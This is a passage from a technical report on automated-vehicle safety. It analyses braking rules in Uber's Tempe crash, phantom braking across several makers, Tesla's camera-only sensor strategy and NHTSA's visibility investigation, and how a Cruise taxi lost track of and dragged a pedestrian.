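These rules left very little room for hard braking. By definition, an emergency already required more than the limits allowed, and a second without braking increased the requirement. Suppose a car at 45 mph has to brake at 8 m/s² to stop before an obstacle 25 metres away. One second later, the obstacle is 5 metres away and the car would need to brake at 39 m/s², more than four times what the Volvo's brakes and tyres could deliver. After the wait, the software could brake hard only if the danger had eased, for instance because a car ahead had sped up. If the obstacle stayed where it was,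 the software sounded the alert and slowed the car gently.

### When the Volvo had to start braking

The following estimates assume a level road and braking that starts immediately, with deceleration rising at the jerk limit to 7 m/s² and then staying constant.

At 45 mph, the car travels 20.1 metres per second. With a jerk limit of 5 m/s³, it covers 25.9 metres while the braking builds up, and slows to 15.2 metres per second. It then needs another 16.5 metres to stop, about 42 metres in all. At its original speed, the car would cover that distance in 2.1 seconds, so it had to start braking at least 2.1 seconds before impact. At that moment, the software still predicted that Elaine Herzberg would travel up the neighbouring lane.

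When the software registered the emergency, the Volvo was travelling at 43.2 mph. Based on the speeds in the NTSB's timeline, it was about 22 metres from the point of impact. The table shows what immediate braking could have achieved from there under Uber's jerk limit at the time and under the higher limit it adopted later.

| Jerk limit | Distance to stop from 45 mph | Latest start before impact | Impact speed if braking began at 1.2 seconds |
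| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 m/s³ (at the time) | 42 m | 2.1 s | 35 mph |
| 20 m/s³ (later) | 32 m | 1.6 s | 23 mph |

The actual impact speed was 39 mph. Removing the one-second wait alone would not have led to hard braking, because Uber's rules also prohibited hard braking that could not prevent a crash. Removing both rules would have lowered the impact speed by only about 4 mph, because the braking built up so gradually. The higher jerk limit would have made the impact much less severe, because at 23 mph the car would have had little more than a third of the energy it had at 39 mph.

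The impact speeds were calculated without the gentle slowing already under way for the right turn, which would lower them to about 31 and 22 mph. The calculation was also based on Herzberg being hit at the same place. With the later jerk limit, the car would have arrived there about a quarter of a second later. She would have walked some 40 centimetres further by then, probably not enough to clear a car about 2 metres wide.

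The car could brake harder than Uber allowed. Stopping within 22 metres would have required an average deceleration of about 8.4 m/s², and Tempe police calculated that the Volvo could reach 9.0 m/s² on that road. But brakes take time to build up force. If deceleration had increased at 20 m/s³ up to that maximum, the car would still have hit the pedestrian at about 16 mph.

### Why Volvo's own emergency braking was off

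The XC90 came from the factory with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could respond to pedestrians and cyclists. Both worked when a person was driving but switched off whenever Uber's system took control.

Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB two technical reasons for not running Volvo's automatic emergency braking (AEB) alongside Uber's system. Uber's added radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. Volvo had also not designed the brake module to choose between commands from two systems. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which command took priority. When testing resumed in December 2018, nine months after the crash, Volvo's warning and AEB were running alongside Uber's system, so the conflict could be solved.

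Volvo simulated what its equipment would have done in Tempe, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's speed and angle. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and automatic emergency braking would have started 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Slowing down gave her time to walk out of the way, so the car did not have to stop.

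This result is optimistic because Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, and the Volvo in Tempe was going slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system was meant to handle pedestrians. The system could slow the car by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian and 30 mph for a cyclist, which would have left it going about 14 to 16 mph.

Physical tests give the simulation some support. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the speed of the Tempe car towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. In tests by Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme, a Volvo S90 with the same generation of equipment avoided a crossing adult at up to 37 mph. So the AEB would probably have reduced the impact speed considerably, though it might not have prevented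 the crash.

### Uber's changes and its false-alarm report

Uber restored Volvo's automatic emergency braking and shortened action suppression in stages before removing it. It also raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ and let the software brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a crash, not prevent it.

Uber told the NTSB that these changes had not increased false alarms or needless hard braking. But by then the company was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. At that speed, the new limits allow a car to stop in about 11 metres, so it can wait to brake until about one second before a collision. At 45 mph, it has to decide 1.6 seconds ahead, when it is harder to tell whether a pedestrian will keep walking. A short, familiar loop also has few surprises. Uber's report is encouraging for slow test driving, but it does not show that the old rules were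 unnecessary at the speed of the Tempe crash.

### Needless braking on public roads

Drivers call sudden braking for no visible reason "phantom braking". On February 16, 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into phantom braking in Tesla's 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (NHTSA, 2022) listed 354 complaints and an estimated 416,000 cars. By the time the agency closed the investigation on June 29, 2026, it covered 695,000 cars and about 25,900 reported incidents, most of them from Tesla's own records.

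According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. The braking came from cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (Tesla's more capable driver-assistance system), not from automatic emergency braking (AEB). Drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator.

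NHTSA identified no collisions and took no action against Tesla. A rough calculation shows why such braking might rarely cause a collision. If a car loses 15 mph in two seconds, braking at about 3.4 m/s², and the driver behind does nothing in that time, the gap between the cars shrinks by less than 7 metres. At 70 mph, even a one-second gap is 31 metres long.

NHTSA found that some of the data were consistent with Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla released software updates to address the unexpected braking in February and March 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Complaints are a poor measure of how often the braking happened, because they rose with news coverage. NHTSA closed the case without ruling out a defect, and it can still act.

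By April 2024, NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints about false activation of automatic emergency braking in Honda CR-Vs and Accords. Reports from all sources included 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries that might be related. Honda suggested that some owners did not understand the system's limits, while many owners complained that dealers could not reproduce the fault or called it normal. Honda's *Product Update* (July 2026) acknowledged that "software programming issues" could cause unexpected deceleration in some of these models and offered an update.

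Driverless taxis have caused crashes in this way too. NHTSA investigated Cruise, then General Motors' driverless-taxi company, after three rear-end crashes. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) counted 7,632 hard-braking events, including justified ones, and concluded that Cruise's vehicles had contributed to ten crashes. Four of these injured a vulnerable road user, a category that includes cyclists and pedestrians. One cause was that the software could wrongly predict the path of someone following closely. Cruise recalled all 1,194 of its vehicles in August 2024 and updated their software, although according to Insurance Journal (2024) it disagreed that a recall was needed.

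Zoox, Amazon's driverless-taxi company, recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025 for a similar problem. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) linked hard braking to four collisions, all with vulnerable road users, three of whom were injured. Zoox said that its software might have "incorrectly anticipated a collision". In the Cruise and Zoox cases, the people hurt by overcautious braking were often those emergency braking is meant to protect.

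### Was it reasonable to hold back the brakes?

Uber had reason to worry about rear-end crashes. Its test vehicles had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed needless braking, but a car that often brakes without cause is more likely to be hit from behind.

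A human at the wheel can sometimes cancel needless braking, as Tesla drivers did with the accelerator, but cannot always prevent a crash. A safety driver was on board in all three crashes that prompted the Cruise investigation, according to Smart Cities Dive. A human can also help a great deal when the software fails to brake for a real hazard. An attentive operator with a foot above the brake can recognise a pedestrian and stop for her, and can ignore a plastic bag that the software mistakes for one. This is an argument for leaving emergencies to the operator while the software still raises many false alarms. The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression of braking "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development.

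That argument supports a short delay better than it supports the rules Uber wrote. The jerk limit already made a brief false alarm fairly harmless. When deceleration increases at 5 m/s³, half a second of braking slows the car by only 1.4 mph, so the software could have started braking at once and released the brakes if the hazard disappeared.

The gentle slowdown after the one-second wait is even harder to defend. The risk of false alarms is a reason to require more evidence before braking, but a hazard that has persisted for a full second is more likely to be real than one that has just appeared. Yet if hard braking could no longer prevent the crash, the software slowed the car only gently.

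Uber's system also did not alert the operator when suppression began, although the rule depended on her taking over. In Tempe, an alert 1.2 seconds before impact would probably have come too late, but in an emergency detected earlier it could have given an operator an extra second. People learn to ignore frequent false alerts, but a false alert, unlike needless braking, cannot cause a rear-end crash.

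The NTSB objected mainly to Uber's safeguards as a whole. It expected an experimental system to make mistakes, and judged the risk by what other safeguards were there to catch them. Uber had switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking, limited its own software's braking and, about five months before the crash, begun testing with one operator per car instead of two. Each decision had a technical or practical reason, but together they left one person to deal with any emergency that the software detected too late.

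## Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

A second kind of sensor can help reduce both misses and false alarms, so most developers of automated cars combine cameras with radar and lidar. Tesla now relies on cameras alone, although in 2016 it was starting to rely more on other sensors.

### Tesla's move to radar and away from it

Tesla began fitting its cars with a forward radar in October 2014 to supplement the camera. On September 11, 2016, four months after the Williston crash, it announced software that would give radar a much larger role. According to Tesla's *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016), the car would eventually brake for objects that only the radar had detected. Elon Musk predicted that the changes would dramatically reduce the number and severity of crashes, as Fowler (2016) reported in *Tesla says it's improving Autopilot by boosting radar*.

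The main problem was false alarms. Tesla explained that metal reflects radar like a mirror, while people are partly transparent to it and wood or painted plastic is almost invisible. If the concave bottom of a soda can faces the car, it can look like a large obstacle. The new software extracted six times as many objects from the same radar hardware. It also compared snapshots taken a tenth of a second apart to separate real objects from stray reflections.

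Road signs and bridges were harder because when a sign hangs beyond a rise, the car appears to be heading straight for it. Neither the map nor GPS gave heights accurately enough to rule out a collision. Tesla planned to solve this with its customers' cars, which would record the positions of stationary objects and whether drivers braked for them. If several cars drove past an object safely, Tesla would add its location to a whitelist.

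Once the data showed that false braking would be rare, Tesla's cars would start to brake gently on radar alone. They would brake at full strength only when the probability of a collision reached about 99.99%. Under the rule that a car should brake when *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*), that threshold makes sense only if a needless hard stop does about 10,000 times as much harm as a crash that braking would prevent. Gentler braking at lower probabilities made the plan less extreme, but Tesla was clearly very worried about false alarms.

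It is unclear how much of this plan Tesla carried out. In the Delray Beach crash two and a half years later, the Model 3's AEB still needed matching detections from the camera and the radar.

Tesla stopped fitting radar to new Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America in May 2021, and to the Model S and Model X in mid-February 2022, according to Motor Authority. It also stopped using the radars already in customers' cars. The test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD) ignored them, according to Teslarati, and in *Disable Front Radar Sensor*, Tesla told technicians to unplug them in Model S cars from 2021 and 2022. In October 2022, Tesla announced that it would also drop its ultrasonic sensors, which detect objects close to the car.

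The first cars Tesla made after dropping radar had limits that the older ones did not. Electrek (2022) reported that Tesla restricted their automatic steering to 75 mph until May 2022. Krisher (2021) reported that Consumer Reports had withdrawn its "Top Pick" status from the cars and that IIHS planned to remove its top award. NHTSA stopped listing the cars as having automatic emergency braking and three other safety features.

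### The case for cameras alone

In April 2021, Musk asked on Twitter which sensor to believe when radar and vision disagree. Suppose the radar detects something stationary ahead and the camera software finds no obstacle. The car may brake for bridges if it trusts the radar, but the radar adds nothing if the car always trusts the camera.

Musk also argued that cameras deliver "several orders of magnitude more bits/sec" than radar or lidar, in a post reproduced in Engadget's *Tesla starts phasing out radar sensors in favor of vision-only Autopilot*. He said radar therefore had to improve the signal-to-noise ratio enough to justify the complexity of adding it. In later private messages to the editor of Electrek, he wrote that vision had become so good that radar made this ratio worse.

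A second sensor can make position estimates better or worse, depending on how the software combines the two. Suppose the camera software estimates a car's sideways position on the road with a typical error of 0.3 metres, and the radar does so with an independent error of 0.9 metres. A simple average has a typical error of 0.47 metres, which is worse than the camera alone. If the software gives the camera nine times as much weight as the radar, the error falls to 0.28 metres.

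Musk's complaint is therefore plausible if the software uses wrong estimates of each sensor's reliability, for example when it matches a bridge's radar reflection to a car below it. With accurate error estimates, an extra sensor cannot increase the error of the best combination. But the gain may be tiny, as it is here, and accurate estimates are hard to get when a sensor's reliability changes with the weather.

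Cost is another reason to use cameras alone. If a radar and its wiring cost $200, a company selling 1.5 million cars a year would save $300 million a year by leaving them out. Its engineers would also no longer have to calibrate the radar or maintain its software.

Cheaper hardware makes it easier to put many cars on the road and learn from their recordings. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) quotes a Tesla post saying that the company's fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or about 200 million miles a day. Recordings from so much driving would include many rare situations. But cars with radar can collect such recordings too, and Tesla's 2016 whitelist depended on them.

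The best-known argument for using cameras alone is that people drive by sight. As Electrek summarised Tesla's view in 2022, roads are designed for humans, who navigate with eyes and brains, so a car should be able to manage with cameras and artificial neural networks. Human drivers show that vision can be enough for ordinary driving, but not that today's cameras and networks match human eyes and brains. People also crash in glare and fog. A driver dazzled by low sun can lower the visor or move their head, while a car's cameras are fixed in place.

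According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe*, Musk wrote that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but that no such radar existed. Electrek's editor replied that it did exist. Electrek also relayed reports that Tesla engineers had warned Musk that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes. On this evidence, the two sides disagreed more about whether the available radar was good enough to be worth adding than about whether good radar would help in principle.

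### The case for lidar and radar

Lidar and radar measure distance directly, while estimates from camera images become much less accurate as the distance grows. If two cameras are 0.2 metres apart and each has a focal length equivalent to 2,000 pixels, an object's position shifts between the two images by:

shift in pixels = 2,000 × 0.2 ÷ distance in metres

At 20 metres the shift is 20 pixels, and an error of a quarter of a pixel changes the estimated distance by about 25 centimetres. At 100 metres the shift is only 4 pixels, and the same error gives an estimate anywhere from 94 to 107 metres. With lidar, a timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres at any range.

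A network can also estimate distance from a single camera, using an object's apparent size and where it meets the road. This works best for familiar objects, so an unusual vehicle can cause errors in both detection and distance. Lidar would still measure the distance to the vehicle's surface.

The sensors also have trouble in different conditions.

| Condition | Cameras | Lidar | Radar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
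| Darkness | Depend on headlights and streetlights | Little effect | No effect |
| Low sun ahead | Glare can wash out the image | Some extra noise | No effect |
| Fog or dust | Distant objects lose contrast | Particles scatter the laser light | Little effect |
| Stationary object ahead | Visible if contrast is good | Measures its shape | Hard to tell from a sign or bridge |
| Colour of a traffic light | Visible | Not measured | Not measured |

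Fog droplets, typically about a hundredth of a millimetre across, scatter lidar's infrared laser light much as they scatter visible light. The waves of a 77 GHz radar are about 4 millimetres long and mostly pass through. Lidar therefore complements cameras well in the dark but poorly in dense fog, where radar helps more.

Tesla itself used to argue for using radar alongside cameras. A post on IPVM, a website about security cameras, quotes Tesla as saying that its radar provided data "on a redundant wavelength" that could penetrate heavy rain, fog and dust.

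### How much a second sensor helps

Suppose that a camera and a second sensor each miss 1% of obstacles, and that the car brakes if either detects one. If the failures are independent, both miss the same obstacle in 1% × 1% = 0.01% of cases, a hundredth as often as the camera alone.

The sensors' failures are not independent if the same weather affects both. Suppose that 2,000 of the 100,000 obstacles appear in fog. The camera misses 40% of those and 0.2% of the others, so its overall miss rate is still about 1%. The table compares two possible second sensors. One has the same miss rates as the camera, and the other misses 1% of obstacles in any weather. In this example, the sensors' failures are independent within each kind of weather.

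| | Missed by camera alone | Missed with a partner that also fails in fog | Missed with a partner that fog does not affect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 obstacles in fog | 800 | 320 | 8 |
| 98,000 obstacles in clear air | 196 | Fewer than 1 | 2 |
| Total | 996 | About 320 | About 10 |

Both of the possible second sensors miss about 1% of obstacles on their own, but one detects two thirds of the obstacles the camera misses and the other detects 99%. Engineers choosing a second sensor should therefore care more about how well it works when the camera fails than about its average performance.

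The benefit disappears if both sensors must agree before the car brakes, as Tesla's AEB required. Even with the better second sensor, the car would fail to brake for nearly 2,000 of the 100,000 obstacles, twice as many as with the camera alone.

Extra sensors do little to prevent errors in later stages of processing. Uber's Volvo had cameras, radar and lidar and detected Elaine Herzberg early enough to stop, but its software predicted that she would stay out of the car's path.

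### Comparing cars with different sensors

The most direct comparison comes from Tesla, which said in 2022 that its radar-free Model 3 and Model Y had kept or improved their safety ratings and braked better for pedestrians, as CarExpert reported. This suggests that removing radar did not make the cars worse at everything. But the radar-free cars were newer and may have had better software, and a crossing pedestrian is a hard target for radar anyway. Standard ratings tests are also a poor guide to performance in glare, fog and dust.

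The IIHS tests of reflective clothing offer some independent evidence for cameras. The Subaru Forester did far better than the other two cars. It has two forward cameras and was the only one of the three without a forward radar, so good camera software can beat a poor combination of camera and radar. The tests do not show how adding a radar would have changed the Forester's performance.

Tesla's switch to cameras alone may have contributed to phantom braking, which would fit some of NHTSA's data. If so, removing radar did not reduce false alarms, as Musk's argument suggests it should have. But reports of phantom braking later fell sharply, even though Tesla did not bring radar back.

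Crash statistics could in principle help compare cameras alone with several kinds of sensor, but outsiders cannot easily sort Tesla's crashes by hardware. In April 2026, a federal judge ruled that the hardware and software versions in Tesla's crash records were confidential, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter that cites a Reuters investigation and calls Tesla's analysis of FSD's safety weak and misleading. Even reliable figures for whole fleets would not isolate the effect of the sensors, because the cars also differ in software, roads and drivers. Comparisons between Teslas and driverless taxis with lidar have the same problem.

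Tesla is better placed to compare the same cars with and without radar, because it switched off the radar in cars already on the road, though their software changed in other ways too. NHTSA has asked Tesla for any such comparisons, and for tests in poor visibility from before and after the switch.

### Detecting that the cameras see poorly

A car with only cameras needs to detect when their images are poor, so that it can slow down or warn the driver. Tesla developed software for this, called degradation detection, when it began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021. The company has not published a full description, but NHTSA has asked for the training data, error counts and "classification threshold" of two versions, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. This request suggests that a trained network scores the images and that the software reacts when the score passes a limit.

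Such a network could learn to recognise large washed-out areas, blurred edges or low contrast. Developers would then have to choose how sensitive to make it. Low sun is common, so a sensitive setting would produce warnings on many ordinary drives, and drivers would learn to ignore them. A less sensitive setting would let the car drive on in some conditions where its cameras can no longer detect a vehicle in time.

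Fog shows why the problem is hard. Suppose it removes 4% of an object's remaining contrast with every metre of distance:

contrast seen by the camera = original contrast × 0.96^distance

A dark truck whose contrast is 0.5 up close has a contrast of 0.22 at 20 metres but only 0.023 at 75 metres, low enough for image noise to hide it. A car at 70 mph needs about 70 metres to stop under firm braking. The lane markings just in front of the car may still be sharp, so software that judges image quality by the nearby road can rate the image as good when the truck is too faint to detect. The detector finds no vehicle, so the road ahead seems clear.

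Developers face a similar problem when they prepare training data. Annotators can label an image as foggy, but if the fog completely hides a truck, they cannot know the truck is there and may mark the image as an example of a safe, empty road.

The warning also has to come early. At 70 mph, a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to look up and brake travels 78 metres before braking starts, and another 70 metres before the car stops. If the software recognises a danger only 100 metres away, that driver cannot stop in time. Glare can begin within a second, when a car comes over a crest or out of the shade.

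In a camera-only car, the software that judges visibility uses the same images as the software that detects vehicles, so one bad image can mislead both. A radar would provide a separate check. If it kept detecting something moving ahead at 60 mph while the camera software found no vehicle there, that would be good reason to distrust the cameras. Disagreement between sensors, which Musk described as a problem, would be useful here because the car could slow down or warn the driver without first determining which sensor was right.

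A dirty or blocked camera is easier to recognise than fog, because the obstruction stays in the same part of the image while the scene moves. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Software to Enable B-Pillar Blindness Detection* describes a recall to enable detection of such blockages for the cameras in the pillars between the front and rear doors. Tesla said that other cameras covered overlapping areas, so a blocked pillar camera alone did not create an unreasonable risk.

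### NHTSA's investigation of FSD in poor visibility

On October 17, 2024, NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 into Tesla's FSD, covering about 2.4 million cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) cited four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, the Tesla killed a pedestrian.

At first, NHTSA asked broadly whether FSD responded properly to poor visibility. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) defined poor visibility as conditions "that the vehicle cannot clear", which excluded ordinary rain and darkness because wipers and headlights can deal with them. The agency also asked how FSD's warnings convey the system's confidence to drivers.

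On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, the stage before it closes a case or seeks a recall. By then it had counted nine crashes, with one person killed and one injured. It had also narrowed the suspected defect to a failure of the degradation detection system to detect poor visibility and warn the driver appropriately.

According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no warning until just before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

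These crashes are some of the best evidence for keeping radar. Car radar works best on vehicles moving in the same direction, and glare, fog and dust barely affect it. But NHTSA has not said that radar would have prevented any of the crashes, or whether the vehicles ahead were moving. If they were stationary, the radar software might have discarded them along with signs and bridges. Radar is also less reliable at detecting pedestrians, so it might not have prevented the fatal crash.

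That crash happened on November 28, 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to its degradation detection the next day. The company later estimated that the update, had it been installed, might have affected three of the nine crashes, which does not mean it would have prevented them. By the same estimate, the update would probably have made no difference to the other six.

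In the summary that opened the new stage, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA raised concerns about both the original software and the update. The agency did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. It extended the investigation to about 3.2 million cars and planned to examine six more recent incidents.

Nine crashes are few for a fleet of this size, but the true number is uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from consistently identifying all crashes, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA has asked how many miles were driven with FSD on. To calculate a useful crash rate, it would also need to know how many of those miles were driven in glare, fog or dust.

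### "Radar Saves Us" and photon counting

On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests. One concerns an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had submitted during the first stage of the investigation. NHTSA wrote that the document appeared "particularly relevant" to changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The agency asked for related emails, meeting notes, technical reports and test records. The document is not public, and readers cannot tell from its title what Tesla tested or concluded.

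NHTSA also asked Tesla about "direct photon-counting". According to the agency, Tesla said on an earnings call in April 2025 that this technique prevents glare from reducing camera performance. NHTSA asked for a technical description, the test results and a list of the cars and software versions that use it. It also wants Tesla to assess whether the technique would have improved detection in each crash.

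The term seems to mean that the software uses the sensor's raw light readings instead of a processed picture. Cameras usually compress a wide range of brightness into fewer levels, which can turn a bright trailer and a slightly darker sky into the same white. Raw readings could preserve the difference, but not where the pixels were saturated. They would also help less in fog or dust, because much of the contrast is lost before the light reaches the camera.

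NHTSA also asked why Tesla made its "FSD Degraded" alert less prominent in 2024 by changing it from red to yellow and removing its chime. The agency asked which conditions the system cannot recognise, how long each step from detection to warning takes, and whether changes to reduce false braking caused more misses. It also asked whether each of 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk was accurate, including a Tesla post saying that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

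Tesla had until August 12 to reply, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to September 23 for eight of the requests, including those about "Radar Saves Us" and photon counting. By early December 2026, no public version of Tesla's answers had appeared, and NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor the end of the investigation. Some answers may stay secret. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidential treatment for an entire earlier reply, so NHTSA had no public version to release.

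## Misread people and vehicles in driverless taxis

The cars in Williston and Tempe each had someone in the driver's seat who could have braked. Cruise and Waymo later ran taxis with that seat empty, so when the software misjudged a person or a vehicle, nobody on board could correct it. Both companies reported several such errors to NHTSA as safety recalls. A recall of driverless taxis is usually a software update, and the company, which owns the cars, has often updated them all before it files the report.

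### How a Cruise taxi lost track of a pedestrian

At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, an empty Cruise taxi and a Nissan with a human driver pulled away side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. Ahead of them, a woman was crossing the road against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the taxi, which ran over her and stopped. The taxi then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with her trapped underneath.

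Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to review the crash and published a redacted version of the review (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the review with a law firm's report on the company's conduct to build a fuller timeline. The table draws on both.

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Taxi's speed (mph) | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −38.3 | Slowing for the light | Lidar detects the woman; the software labels her a pedestrian and tracks her |
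| −7.9 | About 5.5 | She steps into the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | About 13.5 | She leaves the taxi's lane |
| −4.7 | About 15 | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | About 17.6 | The software loses continuous track of her |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the taxi's lane, 6.5 metres ahead |
| −0.3 | About 19 | The software labels her a pedestrian for the last time |
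| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | 18.6 | The taxi hits her |
| +1.78 | 0 | The taxi stops |
| +1.83 | Up to 7.7 | The taxi moves off again, dragging her |
| +8.8 | 0 | The taxi stops for good |

Unlike Uber's software in Tempe, Cruise's labeled the pedestrian correctly from the start and kept that label for more than 35 seconds. It correctly predicted that she would be out of the taxi's lane before the taxi arrived, so the taxi kept accelerating while she was still in the lane. Koopman objects that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and that the extra speed left less time to deal with a surprise.

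About 4.8 seconds before the taxi's impact, the software's predictions for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. According to Exponent, the software checked whether either would get in the taxi's way, but not whether they might hit each other.

After the Nissan hit her, the software detected and labelled her only intermittently. The public version of the review does not fully explain why, but her movement had changed abruptly. A person on the hood of a car travelling at 21.7 mph moves nearly a metre in a tenth of a second, so a tracker still predicting walking pace could have searched for her in the wrong place. She was also tumbling, and few training images are likely to have shown a person in that position.

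As in Tempe, the software lost the history of someone it had been following, but here the cause was a broken track rather than a rule about labels. Koopman calls this the "vanishing pedestrian" because the taxi drove on as if she had left the area. The taxi braked because it detected occupied space ahead, without identifying what occupied it. This fallback was useful, but it came half a second after she landed in the lane and slowed the taxi by only 0.5 mph before impact.

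### Could the taxi have stopped?

Exponent's own stopping calculation seems to contradict its conclusion that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit the pedestrian. Allowing for the delay in the brakes, Exponent found that the taxi could have stopped short of her if the software had requested braking 0.78 seconds before the taxi hit her. The Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds before that point, so software that braked in response to a crash in the next lane would have had ample time to stop the taxi.

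Software that waited for her to enter the taxi's lane would have had no time to react, because she landed there at the last moment when braking could still prevent the collision. Koopman is right that the taxi had "enough time to totally avoid impact" if it responded immediately, but any real system needs some time to detect an object and decide to brake. Braking slightly later could still have made the impact less severe, though Exponent did not calculate by how much.

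Exponent also judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. It allowed 2 to 3 seconds for a driver to react to an unexpected hazard at night and a little over one second to brake, which is more than the 2.9 seconds available. But it accepted that some drivers would have noticed the first collision and responded. Matching a typical driver is a weak defence here, because developers often promote driverless cars for their fast reactions and all-round sensors.

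### Why the taxi moved again

Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver who felt the impact would not have driven on without finding out what had happened. Cruise had programmed its taxis to respond to collisions in several ways, depending on the impact. After a serious frontal impact, the taxi would make an emergency stop and stay there. After a less serious one, it would pull over to the outermost lane to avoid blocking traffic.

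The software determined where an impact had occurred from the tracked position of the object just before contact. The woman was lying so low and so close to the taxi that its body hid all but a raised leg from the lidars. The track therefore put her beside the taxi, so the software recorded a side impact and directed the taxi to pull over.

The taxi was already in the outermost lane, so it did not need to move. But Cruise's map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software did not classify the taxi's position as an acceptable place to stop. If the software had located the impact correctly, or if the map had been right, the taxi would probably have stayed where it was.

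According to Exponent, the missing label made no difference at this point because the software treated anything it hit other than a vehicle as a pedestrian. It did need her position. A side camera recorded her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but neither labelled nor tracked them. The taxi stopped only because her body made its wheels turn at different speeds, which the software interpreted as a mechanical problem.

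The taxi stood still for about a twentieth of a second. Cruise's remote operators connected to it within five seconds, but by then it was already moving. Koopman argues that after losing track of a pedestrian who had probably just been hit, the taxi should have waited for a human to approve any movement. He adds that a safety driver on board could have prevented the dragging.

Poor sensing close to the car also caused problems in other Cruise vehicles. The company recalled its cars the following year over needless braking, which Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) partly attributes to "diminished sensor precision" when other road users followed very closely.

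### What Cruise's recall fixed

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covers 950 vehicles and describes a fault in the collision detection software. Cruise updated the software and stated that the new version would have kept the taxi still after it hit the woman. The recall did not cover the lost track, the late braking or the failure to anticipate the first collision.

Cruise estimated that, without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles in total when this one occurred. The chance of such a crash within five million miles would be about 5% if the true rate were one in 100 million miles, and about 39% if it were one in 10 million. A single crash is not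 enough to determine the rate, but it fits the one-in-10-million estimate better.

Two weeks after the crash, NHTSA had opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians. It reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians and found five collisions, three of which caused injuries. In all five, the car had taken evasive action. The agency closed the case in January 2025, citing the recall and Cruise's closure. Cruise had paused its driverless fleet before installing the update, so the main evidence that the fix worked is the company's own statement.

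### A bus that bends and a pickup towed at an angle

Six months before that crash, on March 23, 2023, a driverless Cruise car rear-ended an articulated city bus, a bus with a flexible joint in the middle. The Robot Report reported an impact speed of about 10 mph, and Claims Journal (2023) moderate damage to the car and no injuries.

Cruise's software had detected the bus without difficulty as it pulled out of a stop, and had perceived its front and rear sections separately. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the rear section then hid the front one from the car. When the bus slowed, the software predicted that the hidden front was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late.

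Suppose a bus is travelling at 15 mph and starts to brake at 2 metres per second squared. In two seconds, its rear bumper moves 9.4 metres. Software that calculates the bus's motion at a constant speed predicts 13.4 metres, so it treats 4 metres of road as clear while the bus still occupies them.

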